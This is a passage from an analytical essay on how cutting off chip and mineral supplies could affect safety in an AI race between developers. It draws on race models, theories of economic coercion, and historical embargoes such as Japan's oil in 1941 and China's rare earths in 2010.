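A cut aimed at one side breaks assumptions that these models rely on. Fudenberg and Koh give both companies the same top speed, and in their cooperative equilibrium a leader may wait for the follower to catch up. A follower short of chips would take longer to catch up. That would make waiting worse for a leader exposed to risk, but it would also preserve the lead for longer. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, a 2025 model of a two-player race, assumes that both sides learn about safety at the same rate. A one-sided cut would probably slow the target's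 safety research as well as its capability work. Roussel and colleagues treat the gap and the winner's advantage as given, but a cut could change both.

### Hurrying before the window closes

The threat of a cut can push a leader to hurry before any supply is cut. The leader in the earlier example, with a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 0.5, expects a payoff of 0.4 if it finishes the race now. If another year of safety research would raise that payoff by a quarter, to 0.5, the leader should wait. But if it expects a cut to halve its lead during that year, waiting is worth only 0.25, and it does better by hurrying. Waiting would then be worthwhile only if the extra year at least doubled its chance of a safe win.

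Stafford and colleagues expect racers with a temporary advantage to take greater risks in the short term. They compare the urge to deploy early with states' reasons for preventive attacks, which theories of trade and war also try to explain.

A developer that expects a supply to be cut can stockpile it or can train and release models sooner. Stockpiling can remove the reason to rush. A two-year stockpile of gallium, for example, would cost a company little, and the company would then not need to finish a model before a cut expected next spring.

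*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) notes that state-of-the-art chips are hard to stockpile. They are expensive and age quickly. At the present rate of improvement, a chip stored for two years does about half as much work per unit of electricity as a new one. A threat to mineral supplies should therefore lead to stockpiling, while a threat to chip supplies gives developers a reason to install every chip they can get and use it immediately. That speeds up the race even if the supply is never cut.

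The supplier may also be tempted to act early, because its leverage will be weaker in five years if its customers are building replacements.

The argument is weaker when the decisive advance is far away. If that advance is a decade off, a developer that expects its chip supply to be cut next year gains little by releasing a poorly tested model this year, because its rival will have time to catch up. A threatened cut is much more dangerous if both sides believe the advance is close. Developers may also already be running every chip they own, in which case fear of a cut would affect their chip orders before it affected their safety tests.

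### Many companies, paying customers and new suppliers

Most of these models have two racers, while the real race has several American companies as well as Chinese ones. Armstrong and colleagues find that with more teams, how safely the leader works depends on its lead over the second-place team. If capabilities are random between 0 and 1 and enmity is 1, the average chance of disaster rises from 67 percent with two teams to 83 percent with five. A shortage that drove out the weaker teams could therefore reduce the danger.

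Cutting off China's supply may increase safety less than the two-player formula suggests. If enmity differs between rivals, the leader's safety is limited by the rival with the lowest ratio of lead to enmity. For example, an American company might lead a Chinese rival by 0.2 with an enmity of 0.5, and an American rival by 0.1 with an enmity of 0.2. The Chinese rival limits the company's safety to 0.4, while the American rival alone would limit it to 0.5. A cut that widens the lead over the Chinese rival to 0.3 would allow a safety of 0.6 in a two-player race, but the American rival still limits it to 0.5. If the American rival already set the lower limit, the cut would not raise safety at all.

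Commercial competition alone can keep the pressure to race high, and each company races harder when it has more competitors. In the three-company scenario, Gan estimates that a shared limit on research would extend the 18 months to 69.

Companies also sell their models while they race. In Gan's scenario, half of each company's compute goes to making models more capable, 5 percent to safety research and 45 percent to serving customers. A company that lost a fifth of its chips could take the whole loss from the customers' share and leave both kinds of research unchanged. Real companies need revenue to pay for the next data center, so they might keep serving customers and slow their research, or take chips from the safety teams, which earn nothing directly. Gan's model leaves customer income out of the companies' payoffs and fixes their safety effort, so it can't predict which they would choose.

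The models also barely allow for states replacing a lost supply. Emery-Xu and colleagues treat budgets as fixed because, they argue, such races are usually too short for states to raise them much. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) cites an argument that American chip controls may be speeding up Chinese progress by forcing engineers to use limited compute more efficiently. If the follower finds a way around the cut, the lead can return to its old size while the enmity from the cut remains. In the worked example, when the lead returns to 0.2 and enmity stays at 1, safety is 0.2, half its level before the cut.

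## Why does dependence lead some states to restraint and others to force?

In race models, the modeler chooses a number for enmity. Theories of trade and conflict offer explanations for where enmity comes from, and for why a state that relies on another for something vital sometimes gives way, sometimes builds a replacement and sometimes goes to war. These theories are mostly about trade, oil and banking, not chips.

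### How dependence becomes power

The economist Albert Hirschman published *National Power and the Structure of Foreign Trade* in 1945 to explain how Germany had put economic pressure on its neighbors before the Second World War. Trade between a large country and a small one benefits both, but they don't depend on it equally. Suppose a small country sells half its exports to a large neighbor, and those goods make up 2 percent of the neighbor's imports. If trade stops, the small country loses half its export income, while the large one has to replace 2 percent of its imports. The large country can therefore ask for political favors in return for continuing to trade.

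According to Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger (2025), in *Putting Economics Back Into Geoeconomics*, Adam Smith expected free trade to remove this danger because commerce would run through so many channels that losing one would hardly matter. Hirschman disagreed. He devised an index of how concentrated a country's trade was, which was the origin of the concentration index that regulators now apply to companies. His remedy was to hand some economic sovereignty to an international body.

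A supplier's share of trade can be a poor guide to the damage it could do. Veetil (2026), in *How Vulnerable is India's Economy to Foreign Sanctions?*, simulated what would happen if one foreign industry at a time stopped selling to India and sold its goods elsewhere. Of more than 3,500 such cuts, nearly all of the 20 most damaging came from fossil fuels, mining and related industries. The main exception was Singapore's shipping industry. Some cuts partly offset themselves. For example, if a country stops selling coal to India, steelmakers elsewhere may get more coal and sell India more steel.

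Hirschman studied pairs of countries, while Farrell and Newman (2019), in *Weaponised interdependence*, study networks in which a few hubs handle most of the traffic. Companies create hubs because hubs are efficient. Banks, for example, send payment instructions through the messaging service SWIFT because other banks already use it. A state with legal authority over a hub can watch what passes through it, which Farrell and Newman call the panopticon effect, or shut others out, which they call the chokepoint effect. Drezner (2020), in *The Uses and Abuses of Weaponized Interdependence*, describes this power as a bargaining advantage over others in the network.

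A state with authority over a hub also needs agencies and laws that can use it. The United States and its European allies could together use SWIFT both to collect data and to cut countries off. On the internet, American agencies could collect data that passed through American companies, but the government had no legal means to make those companies cut off other countries.

Farrell and Newman note that oil has too many sellers for anyone to control it from a single point. Refined gallium comes much closer to having such a point, and export licensing lets China both block sales and learn who wants the metal and why. But a factory can buy gallium from a new refinery whether or not anyone else does, while a bank that leaves SWIFT has to persuade its partners to leave too. Given time, a mineral chokepoint should therefore be easier to escape than a financial one.

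### When a target gives in

Clayton and colleagues treat a threat as an offer that the target can refuse. The target compares the cost of the concession with what it expects to lose if the supplier carries out the threat. If k is the cost of the concession, q the probability that the supplier follows through, and L the loss after the target has switched to the best substitutes it can find, the target yields only if

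k < q × L.

Their simplest model also gives a formula for L. If the supplier controls goods that make up a share Ω of the target's spending on inputs, cutting them off reduces output by

L = 1 − (1 − Ω)^(β/(σ − 1)).

Here σ measures how easily the target can replace one input with another, and β, between 0 and 1, measures how much output grows when the target buys more of everything. The formula applies only if σ is above 1, because at or below 1 every input is indispensable and the cut stops production.

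Suppose the supplier controls 30 percent of the target's spending, σ is 3 and β is 0.8. The exponent is then 0.4, and 0.7^0.4 is about 0.867, so a cutoff would reduce the target's output by 13.3 percent. If the target is sure the supplier will follow through, it will accept a demand that costs it 10 percent of its output. If it thinks the chance is only 70 percent, its expected loss is 9.3 percent and it will refuse.

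It is often reasonable to doubt a supplier's threat to cut off exports, because a cut also hurts the supplier, which has to find other buyers and may have to lower its price. Clayton and colleagues point out that a supplier with many customers still has a reason to carry out the threat, so that its other customers believe the next one.

A threat is weaker when the target can more easily replace the goods being withheld. In the example, the loss falls from 13.3 to 6.9 percent if σ rises from 3 to 5. A supplier can strengthen its threat by covering several goods at once. *A Framework for Geoeconomics* (2026), by the same three economists, argues that a dominant state's power comes from its ability to coordinate threats across unrelated dealings. If the supplier in the example could also withhold goods worth another 20 percent of the target's spending, the loss would rise to 24 percent.

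The time needed to replace gallium matters more than the amount spent on it. Gallium is cheap, so the formula would put the loss near zero if buyers could replace it easily. But they first need new refineries and redesigned parts, which take a few years. A threat to withhold gallium is therefore strongest against a country with small stocks and a problem it must solve soon.

### How a threat wears out

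A target that expects more threats can prepare for them. In *A Theory of Economic Coercion and Fragmentation* (2026), Clayton and colleagues study governments that subsidize domestic alternatives or restrict the use of foreign inputs before another state makes demands of them.

Suppose the target in the example can halve its dependence, from 30 to 15 percent of its spending, by giving up 2 percent of its output. A cut would then cost 6.3 percent of output instead of 13.3. If the target expects the supplier to demand as much as it can get, preparing is worthwhile because the worst total cost falls from 13.3 percent to 8.3. The supplier's next demand can't exceed 6.3 percent, less than half the previous limit.

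The supplier might do better by asking for less. If the target believed a promise never to demand more than 7 percent, it would rather pay 7 percent than spend 2 percent on preparations and still face a demand of 6.3 percent. The supplier would then get 7 percent instead of 6.3. This is why Clayton and colleagues find that a dominant power can gain from rules that limit only itself. But it is hard to make such a promise believable, especially to a rival.

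They also find that a supplier's power rises steeply as it nears full control of an input. In their formula, power is proportional to log(1/(1 − share)), which is 3.0 at a 95 percent share and 1.9 at 85 percent, so losing those ten points would cut the supplier's power by over a third. For a metal like gallium, a fall from 99 to 90 percent would halve it. This assumes that the new suppliers' metal is good enough and that buyers have had time to switch to it.

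In the 2026 model, each government ignores the harm its preparations do to other countries, so together they give up too many of the gains from trade. They would all be better off without the coercion or the defenses against it.

Farrell and Newman saw the same reaction in China, whose government appears to have rethought its reliance on foreign chips after the United States cut the Chinese company ZTE off from its suppliers. They think a dominant state should worry even more about its allies, which already control some hubs and could build others.

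### Why rivals concede least

In his earlier book *The Sanctions Paradox* (1999), Drezner argues that governments mostly sanction their rivals, although rivals are the least likely to concede. He attributes this to both sides expecting further conflict.

A state has more to lose by conceding to a rival than the thing it concedes, because the concession may strengthen the rival in their next dispute and invite further demands. Suppose a supplier makes the same demand of an ally and a rival, and each would certainly lose 13.3 percent of its output by refusing and 8 percent by conceding. The ally expects no further trouble, so it concedes. The rival expects that conceding would lead it to lose another 6 percent in later disputes, for a total of 14 percent, so it refuses.

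A state that expects further conflict is also more willing to impose sanctions, because it cares how much its rival loses compared with its own losses. It might accept a 3 percent loss to inflict a 13 percent loss on a rival, but the same losses would give it a reason not to sanction an ally. Threats against rivals are therefore believable and more common, but they seldom succeed, whereas threats against allies often would.

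Successes are hard to count because a threat that works never becomes a sanction. Veetil cites a dataset of 1,412 sanctions cases from 1945 to 2005, in which the sender imposed sanctions 845 times and only threatened them 567 times. Counting only the 845 would miss the easiest successes, but the 567 include both cases where the target gave in and cases where the sender backed down, so we can't tell from these totals how often threats work.

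The Suez crisis fits Drezner's account. When Britain sent troops to the canal, the United States threatened to withhold support for the pound, and Britain withdrew them. As an ally, Britain had little reason to fear that Washington would use the concession against it later.

Drezner's model treats each government as a single rational actor. *Indirect Geoeconomic Influence* (Gurney, Fu and colleagues, 2026) models the companies, citizens and officials inside the target. In this model, pressure can work through all of these groups until the government notices who is behind it. After that, the government increasingly resists. The model has not been fitted to real cases, but it suggests that a public export ban, which identifies its sender on the first day, will meet resistance sooner than a quiet delay in issuing licenses.

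### Expecting trade to end

Political scientists have long disagreed about whether trade prevents war. Snyder (2016) summarizes the two sides in *Trade Expectations and Great Power Conflict*. Liberals hold that trade makes war more expensive and so promotes peace. Realists, who see states mainly as competitors for security, hold that dependence is a weakness a state may try to escape by seizing the resources it needs.

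Dale Copeland, in *Economic Interdependence and War* (2015), argues that dependence can lead to restraint or force, depending on what leaders expect. A state that expects trade to continue has a reason to keep the peace, while one that expects to lose access to materials and markets has a reason to act while it still can, like the racer with a closing window in the race models.

The level of trade alone can't predict whether a state will go to war. Suppose continued trade is worth 10 to a state, and being cut off is worth −20 because its factories rely on the imports. Starting a war is worth −2, after counting possible gains. If the state thinks trade has a 90 percent chance of continuing, peace is worth 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 20 = 7. If it puts the chance at 50 percent, peace is worth 5 − 10 = −5, and war looks better. War looks better whenever the chance is below 60 percent, even though the amount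 of trade is the same.

A supplier might threaten to cut off trade only to win a concession, but if the target concludes that the trade won't last, it has less reason to keep the peace. Copeland calls the result a trade-security spiral, in which each side tries to reduce its dependence and so confirms the other's fears. He expects the more dependent state to make the decisive move. In a race to build AI, the same fear could increase enmity, and with it the pressure to cut back on safety, long before anyone considered war.

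War is costly for both sides, so both can gain from a deal that avoids it. Clayton and colleagues cite James Fearon's argument that bargaining fails when the sides hide information or can't commit themselves to a deal. Chokepoints can cause both problems. A buyer may conceal the size of its stocks, and a supplier that reopens trade today can't easily prove that it won't close it again next year.

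Copeland examined 40 periods of crisis and war among great powers between 1790 and 1991 and found that economic interdependence played a moderate to strong part in 30 of them, according to the online magazine Responsible Statecraft. The political scientist Benjamin Fordham objects that Copeland chose only crises, wars and the years leading up to them (McAllister, Fordham and colleagues, *Roundtable, Volume VIII, No. 11*, 2016). That leaves out long peaceful relationships, such as Britain's with the United States after their dispute of 1895 and 1896, so it may understate how often trade prevents conflict. He also thinks Copeland neglects domestic politics, such as the assassinations in Japan before Pearl Harbor, which helped determine who was left to decide on war.

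Trade statistics give Copeland's theory little support, though they are not a direct test of it. Fan, Wo and Xiang (2026), in *Geopolitical Barriers to Globalization*, scored relations between pairs of countries from 1950 to 2024. A lasting improvement in relations, about as large as the deterioration between the United States and China around 2018, raised trade by about 22 percent in the long run. But when changes in transport costs altered trade, they found little sign that political relations changed afterward. Politics seems to affect trade more than trade affects politics. However, Copeland is concerned with changes like a rival's decision to cut off a vital supply, which is very different from cheaper freight.

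### The fear of blockade

The historian Nicholas Mulder argues in *The Economic Weapon* (2022) that a threat of sanctions meant to prevent war can help cause one. After the Allied blockade of Germany in the First World War, the League of Nations adopted economic sanctions as a punishment for members that started wars. The threat worked on small states. Yugoslavia backed down in 1921 and Greece in 1925.

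Larger powers drew a different lesson. When the League imposed sanctions on Italy for invading Ethiopia in 1935, Germany and Japan could see what might happen to them. By Mulder's account, the fear of blockade pushed all three countries toward self-sufficiency, and then toward conquering territory that could supply what they couldn't produce at home. In Copeland's theory, leaders must expect their own trade to end before they turn to force, but in Mulder's history, watching another country lose its trade could be enough.

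Germany, Italy and Japan had expansionist ambitions regardless of their dependence on imports. A government preparing for a war it already wants will also stockpile fuel and build synthetic fuel plants, so these programs alone don't show that fear of being cut off came first. Better evidence would be programs that sped up soon after a sanction or threat, or private records in which leaders named blockade as the reason for them.

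### How rarely states fight for resources

Emily Meierding, a political scientist, argues in *The Oil Wars Myth* (2020) that states almost never start major wars to take oil. Conquest is rarely profitable because the invader has to fight its way in, control a hostile population, withstand other countries' reactions and find companies willing to invest in the captured fields. States do skirmish over oil, and they seize it in wars already under way. Her main exceptions are Japan's attack on the Dutch East Indies in 1941 and Iraq's invasion of Kuwait in 1990, which she attributes to leaders' fear for their survival, not to greed.

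The best reply is that Copeland and Mulder would also expect those exceptions, because their theories concern the fear of losing a supply, not the wish to own more of it. Japan had just lost most of its oil imports to an American-led embargo. Wars between states are rare, so even one or two with this cause can matter a lot. Oil can also lead to war without anyone trying to seize it. Jeff Colgan's *Fueling the Fire* (2013) links between a quarter and a half of interstate wars since 1973 to oil through several mechanisms, only one of which is conquest.

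Meierding's case against conquest is even stronger for the minerals behind AI than for oil. The refineries that make gallium a chokepoint are inside a nuclear-armed state, and other countries could recover the metal from their own alumina plants. Taiwan's chip factories are more valuable and harder to copy, but a conqueror would still need foreign machines, chemicals and engineers to run them. Using force to cut off a supply is much easier than using it to seize one, as Iran showed at the Strait of Hormuz in a war that did not start over helium or chips.

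### Conditions that evidence can test

- **Substitutes.** By Hirschman's reasoning and the bargaining condition, a target gives in if the demand costs less than the loss it expects after switching suppliers. It refuses if it has large stocks or good alternatives, or doubts the threat.
- **Restraint by the supplier.** Clayton and colleagues expect a supplier that limits its demands to keep its customers, and one that presses its advantage to drive them to alternatives. Spending on replacements should then jump after a threat.
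- **Expected conflict.** Drezner's paradox predicts that allies concede more often than rivals facing similar losses.
- **Expected trade.** On Copeland's theory, a dependent state stays peaceful while its leaders expect supplies to continue and turns aggressive when they don't. Their forecasts should worsen before they act, even if trade is still high.
- **Fear of blockade.** Mulder's account implies that sanctions restrain small, exposed states but push larger ones toward self-sufficiency and, if they can't produce what they need, toward conquest.
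- **The rewards of force.** If Meierding is right, states will rarely start a war to seize a resource, and the exceptions will involve leaders who think their survival is at stake.

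## What happened when states cut off oil, nitrates and rare earths?

Germany lost its supply of nitrates in 1914, and Japan lost its supply of oil in 1941. In 1973 Arab producers stopped selling oil to the United States and the Netherlands, and in 2010 Chinese rare earths stopped reaching Japan for about two months. Historians know these four cutoffs well enough to compare how dependent each target was, how long its stocks would last, what the supplying side wanted, how the target responded and how long the pressure worked.

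### Germany's nitrates, 1914 to 1918

In 1914, armies needed nitric acid to make explosives, and chemists made the acid mostly from sodium nitrate, a salt mined in the desert of northern Chile. Farmers used the same salt as fertilizer. Before the war, Germany bought about 750,000 tons of it a year. This contained some 120,000 tons of nitrogen, about half of what Germany used. Most of the rest came from ammonia recovered from coke ovens.

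The British navy cut off this trade soon after the war began in August. Germany had planned for a short war and had no large reserve. Walther Rathenau, the industrialist who ran the War Ministry's new raw materials office, found that stocks of many materials would last less than a year. The army gained a little time by capturing nitrate in the port of Antwerp. Britain wanted to defeat Germany, so Germany could not have ended the blockade with a small concession.

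A replacement already existed on a small scale. In 1909 the chemist Fritz Haber had shown that nitrogen from the air combines with hydrogen to form ammonia under high pressure over a catalyst. Carl Bosch's engineers at the chemical company BASF opened the first factory to use the process, at Oppau, in 1913. In 1914 it made about 20 tons of ammonia a day. That amounts to about 6,000 tons of nitrogen a year, a twentieth of what had come from Chile.

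Making explosives also requires turning the ammonia into nitric acid. In the autumn of 1914 Bosch promised the army that BASF would do this on a large scale, and its Oppau plant began doing so in May 1915, nine months into the war. The government then helped pay for a bigger ammonia plant at Leuna, farther from French aircraft, which opened in 1917. By 1918 the two plants were making roughly 100,000 tons of nitrogen a year.

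The German army therefore kept its guns supplied despite the blockade, but it took much of the nitrogen that farmers needed. Fertilizer use fell by about half, harvests shrank, and hunger contributed to hundreds of thousands of civilian deaths before the Allies lifted the blockade in July 1919.

BASF had built Oppau to sell fertilizer and would probably have expanded it anyway. The war added state money, a guaranteed buyer and urgency, but the difficult work of inventing the process was already done. If the blockade had started ten years earlier, Germany would have had no process to scale up. Chile suffered much of the long-term harm, although it had not imposed the blockade. Its share of the world's nitrogen supply fell from over half before the war to around a tenth by the early 1930s.

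### Japan's oil, 1941

Japan imported over 90 percent of its oil, but the American share of those imports is less certain. By Maechling's figures in *Pearl Harbor 1941*, the United States supplied 26 of 30.6 million barrels in 1939 (85 percent) and 23 of 37.1 million in 1940 (62 percent). *Japan's Decision for War in 1941* (Record, 2009) puts the share at 75 to 80 percent.

Japan had been fighting in China since 1937. In July 1941 its troops moved into southern Indochina, a French colony within reach of British Malaya and the oil fields of the Dutch East Indies. On July 26 President Franklin Roosevelt froze Japanese assets in the United States, so Japan needed American permission for every purchase there.

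Roosevelt meant to keep selling Japan some oil. According to Record, he saw the freeze as a noose he could tighten from time to time, and he expected a complete cutoff to send Japan into the Dutch East Indies. But hardliners at the State and Treasury departments, among them Dean Acheson, approved no requests. When Roosevelt discovered in August that all oil shipments had stopped, he let the cutoff stand. Britain and the Netherlands also froze Japanese assets.

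Japan had prepared for the oil cutoff by storing about 54 million barrels, 29 million of them for the navy, according to Maechling. American officials had allowed it to buy well ahead of its needs. In *The Export of Petroleum Products to Japan*, Yost, a State Department official, counted 9.2 million barrels of gasoline that the department had licensed for Japan since restrictions began in July 1940. That was more than twice what Japan imported from all sources in a normal prewar year.

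Japan used about 32 million barrels of oil a year and made about 3 million barrels of synthetic fuel a year. By the rule for time to shortage, its stock of 54 million barrels would have lasted 54 / (32 − 3) = 1.9 years, or 22 months. Record estimates 18 to 24 months of normal use, and less if Japan fought a major campaign.

Japan's leaders gave the emperor different estimates of how long the country's oil would last. Morton writes in *Japan's Decision for War* that the navy's chief of staff, Osami Nagano, said the fleet had enough for a year and a half of war. Teiichi Suzuki, the head of the government's Planning Board, warned in September that liquid fuel would run out by the following June or July (*Explanation by President of the Planning Board Suzuki at the Imperial Conference*). To empty the whole stockpile by then, Japan would have had to use about 65 million barrels a year, twice its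 peacetime consumption, so Suzuki may have been assuming a war or counting only part of the stock.

In return for restoring trade, Washington wanted Japan to leave its alliance with Germany and Italy and to withdraw from Indochina and China. Record thinks no great power would have accepted this. The historian Akira Iriye suggests in *American reaction* that in the summer Japan could have regained its oil by leaving Indochina, and that Washington demanded withdrawal from China only from September. Butow (1996), in *How Roosevelt Attacked Japan at Pearl Harbor*, writes that the American note of November 26 set no date for the withdrawals and didn't mention Manchuria, which Japan had seized in 1931. By the time the Japanese government examined the note, its fleet was already on the way to Hawaii.

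The embargo did persuade some of Japan's leaders to seek a settlement. Nagano advised dropping the alliance and reaching an agreement with the United States, and Prime Minister Fumimaro Konoye proposed a meeting with Roosevelt. The army objected. On September 6 the leaders agreed that Japan would decide on war if diplomacy showed no prospect of success by early October, according to *Decision Following the Imperial Conference of September 6, 1941*. Japan still had most of its oil reserves when it attacked on December 7, four and a half months after the freeze.

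### Did the embargo cause the war or set its date?

Some evidence suggests that the embargo caused the war. *Shift of Emphasis in National Policy from Political to Military Strategy*, a postwar study of Japanese planning, describes the embargo as a complete surprise to the government and high command. Until then the navy had made only rough studies of a total war with the United States and Britain. The study concludes that the embargo, together with the Dutch refusal to sell oil, "virtually forced" Japan to plan for one. Maechling argues that the navy, diplomats and business leaders could tolerate American hostility as long as Japan could still get oil.

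Other evidence suggests that the embargo determined when war began. Morton points out that Japan's leaders had agreed on the southward advance on July 2, 1941, more than three weeks before the freeze, and had resolved not to be deterred by the possibility of war with Britain and the United States. In December 1940, the army had already ordered three divisions to train for the tropics. Butow calls the freeze a long-delayed response to repeated Japanese aggression. Record thinks the embargo provoked Japan, but also that war was probably inevitable by the end of 1941.

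American historians have also disagreed about Washington's motives. Pash's *The China Card* contrasts Charles Beard, who accused Roosevelt of secretly maneuvering Japan into war, with Herbert Feis, who blamed rigid diplomacy and infighting among officials. Marshall (1995) argues in *To Have and Have Not* that the United States was defending its own access to rubber and tin from Southeast Asia. If so, each side feared the other would cut off its supplies.

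The stronger case is that the embargo set the date of Japan's entry into the war. Japan already wanted to control Southeast Asia before it lost American oil, but the timetable its leaders discussed in September 1941 depended heavily on fuel. In *Explanation by Chief of Naval General Staff Nagano at the Imperial Conference*, Admiral Nagano told them that oil stocks were shrinking daily and that American forces would be difficult to oppose by the second half of 1942. Without the embargo, Japan might have waited into 1942 and seen Germany's advance in Russia stall, but it is impossible to know whether it would then have stayed out of the war.

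### Arab oil, 1973 and 1974

In October 1973, during Israel's war with Egypt and Syria, Arab oil producers announced they would cut output every month until Israel left the land it had occupied in 1967. Most of them also banned sales to the United States, which was arming Israel, and to the Netherlands. Arab oil made up less than a tenth of American oil consumption, but most of Western Europe's and close to half of Japan's.

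An earlier Arab embargo, in 1967, had failed because American producers could pump more from spare wells. By 1973 they were already producing as much as they could, and the industrial countries had no shared reserve to draw on.

The ban on particular countries did little by itself. Oil companies sent Iranian, Nigerian and Venezuelan oil to the embargoed countries and Arab oil to everyone else, which spread the shortage fairly evenly. But the Arab producers had also cut their output, and rerouting could not replace the lost oil. Daniel Yergin's history of the oil industry, *The Prize* (1991), puts the net loss in December at 4.4 million barrels a day, about 9 percent of the non-communist world's supply.

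Oil prices rose for the producers' friends and enemies, and for poor countries with no part in the dispute. The official price of Gulf oil went from about $3 a barrel in early October to $11.65 in January, partly because the producers themselves raised it.

The producers got some of what they wanted. In November 1973 the European Community and Japan issued statements more sympathetic to the Arab position, which was a small concession. The United States helped arrange a limited Israeli pullback from the Suez Canal in January 1974, but Washington wanted such a deal anyway, so it is hard to tell how much the embargo hastened it. Most producers lifted the ban on the United States in March, after five months, while Israel still held nearly all of the disputed land.

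The embargo also led its targets to work together through the International Energy Agency, which sixteen industrial countries founded in November 1974. Members agreed to hold emergency stocks, at first equal to 60 days of net imports and later 90, and to share oil if supply fell by 7 percent or more. The United States authorized its Strategic Petroleum Reserve in 1975.

This cooperation was possible because the targets were mostly allies and faced the same shortage. Even so, France stayed out of the agency until 1992, partly to protect its relations with Arab producers. The agreement made a future embargo less effective, but it did not include the suppliers.

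### Rare earths, 2010

In September 2010 a Chinese fishing boat collided with Japanese patrol vessels near the Senkaku Islands, which Japan controls and China claims as the Diaoyu. Japan detained the captain. China then supplied over 90 percent of Japan's rare earths, and Japanese companies probably had enough in stock for several months. Global Trade Alert, a database of trade restrictions, records a Chinese ban on rare earth exports to Japan from September 21 to November 20.

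China never announced a ban on rare earth exports to Japan. Reuters' *China denies rare earth ban on Japan* (2010) quoted a Chinese trade official who rejected the reports, and Premier Wen Jiabao later rejected them too. The best evidence of a stoppage comes from Japanese buyers. *Politics, markets, and rare commodities* (Vekasi, 2018) describes a Japanese government survey from October 2010 that 66 of 152 companies answered. All 31 respondents that traded in rare earths reported some difficulty importing them. Thirty-five percent said that Chinese customs had refused their exports, and 45 percent said that goods had been stopped in the customs area.

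Some analysts doubt that China imposed a ban, either because the changes in Japan's import figures don't fit one or because buyers were complaining about Chinese limits before the collision. East Asia Forum's *Did China really ban rare earth metals exports to Japan?* (2013) examines the question. Vekasi notes that Japanese companies had a reason to exaggerate. The survey still makes an informal stoppage at customs likely, though it can't show who ordered it. Shipments stopped and resumed without official notice, according to Carnegie Council's *Rare Earths Diplomacy* (2010).

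Japan released the captain on September 24, days after the first reports of the stoppage, and many Japanese saw this as giving in. China had also canceled official meetings and detained four Japanese employees of a construction company, so rare earths were only part of the pressure. If the stoppage was meant to free the captain, it should have ended with his release, but it went on for eight more weeks. Japan made no concessions on who owns the islands.

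#### Prices, and a ruling on quotas

China's rare earth export quotas, which applied to all countries, probably did more than the stoppage to raise prices. China had limited exports for years, and in July 2010, two months before the collision, it cut the quota for the rest of the year by 72 percent. Prices peaked in the summer of 2011, when some rare earths cost about ten times as much as in early 2010. Most of that increase was gone by the end of 2012.

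The United States, the European Union and Japan challenged China's quotas at the World Trade Organization (WTO). In 2014 the WTO ruled against China, rejecting its argument that the quotas protected the environment. China ended them at the start of 2015, but the ruling came too late to help buyers because prices had already collapsed.

#### Did the market defeat the cutoff?

Gholz and Hughes (2021), in *Market structure and economic sanctions*, treat the episode as close to a best case for a successful sanction, since China controlled nearly all of the supply. They find that market adjustments still kept the cost to Japan small. Gholz describes some of these adjustments in *Rare Earth Elements and National Security* (2014). Smugglers and exporters got around the quotas, for instance by selling lightly processed alloys that the quotas didn't cover. Oil refiners and magnet makers used less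 rare earth material. High prices also brought money to mines in Australia and California that companies had begun to develop before 2010.

Vekasi gives the Japanese government more of the credit. It offered about 42 billion yen ($513 million) in subsidies, which went to 160 projects. Of these, 65 aimed to reduce or replace rare earths in products and 62 to recycle them, while only seven looked for new suppliers. Diplomats also courted countries with rare earth deposits, including Kazakhstan and Vietnam.

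To separate the effect of politics from that of prices, Vekasi compares Japan with the United States, which faced the same quotas but no stoppage aimed at it. Before 2010, both countries had a concentration index of roughly 8,000 for their rare earth imports. Japan's fell to around 4,000, while the American index fell but rose back to about 6,000 by 2013 and 2014. Vekasi concludes that quotas and prices don't fully explain Japan's response. The comparison is weakened by Japan's far greater use of rare earths, which gave it more reason to diversify in any case.

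What happened to the new mines also counts against a pure market explanation. The market got Japan through the shortage, but its government kept the alternative supplier in business afterward. Soon after the stoppage, Japan's state resources agency and the trading company Sojitz agreed to put $250 million into Lynas, an Australian company with a mine at home and a refinery in Malaysia, in return for a long-term share of its output. When prices fell, Lynas nearly failed, and its Japanese lenders eased the terms of its loans. Molycorp, which ran the Californian mine without such a backer, went bankrupt in 2015.

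China's share of Japan's rare earth imports by weight fell from over 90 percent to about 60 percent by early 2018. Japan's dependence fell by less than this because, as Vekasi notes, many imports from Vietnam had come from Chinese mines. The trade data also lump all the rare earths together, so they don't show how much Japan still relied on China for the scarcer heavy ones.

China's restrictions also spurred innovation in foreign industries that use rare earths, and may have helped the industries they were meant to hold back, according to *Trade and industrial policy in supply chains*. When the islands dispute flared up again in 2012, China did not repeat the stoppage. Ifri's *Rare Earths and the East China Sea* (2012) judged that the risk to China had grown and that the likely harm to Japan was much lower. China still had some leverage, though less than before, and it imposed new curbs on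 Japan in 2026.

### The four cases side by side

| | Germany, 1914 | Japan, 1941 | United States and allies, 1973 | Japan, 2010 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dependence | Half of its nitrogen came from Chile | Over 90% of its oil was imported, mostly from the United States | Arab oil: under a tenth of American use, most of Western Europe's | Over 90% of its rare earths came from China |
| Stocks | Less than a year | About 10 months to 2 years, by different estimates | No shared reserve | Several months |
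| Demand | Defeat | Leave Indochina and China, and end the alliance with Germany | Israel to leave land occupied in 1967 | None stated; China wanted the captain freed |
| Response | Made nitrogen from air | Attacked | Shared the shortage, then built reserves | Freed the captain and paid for other suppliers |
| How long the pressure worked | 9 months on explosives, the whole war on food | 4½ months, until the attack | 5 months on the United States | 2 months; much weaker by 2012 |

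Japan in 1941 differed from the other targets in two ways. It had no way to make or buy enough oil in time, and weakly defended colonies nearby produced enough to meet its needs. The Dutch East Indies produced about 55 million barrels a year, well above Japan's total use.

Four cases can't show how often cutoffs succeed, especially since these are famous because something dramatic followed.

### How often sanctions work

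The best-known estimate of how often sanctions work comes from *Economic Sanctions Reconsidered* (2007), by Gary Hufbauer, Jeffrey Schott and colleagues. It rates 70 of 204 episodes since the First World War (34 percent) as at least partly successful. Sanctions succeeded in 22 of 43 cases (51 percent) when they sought a modest change, such as the release of a prisoner, but in four of 19 (21 percent) when they were meant to stop a military adventure. By this measure, the American demand on Japan in 1941 was among the least likely to succeed, and China's 2010 demand that Japan release a fishing captain was among the most likely.

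The number of successes depends heavily on how success is defined. In *Why Economic Sanctions Do Not Work* (1997), the political scientist Robert Pape reviewed an earlier version of the list, which had 40 successes in 115 cases, and accepted only five of the 40. He found that force, or the threat of it, had settled 18 of them. In another eight he saw no evidence that the target had conceded. Deciding whether a sanction worked therefore partly means judging what else affected the outcome, as with the Israeli pullback in 1974.

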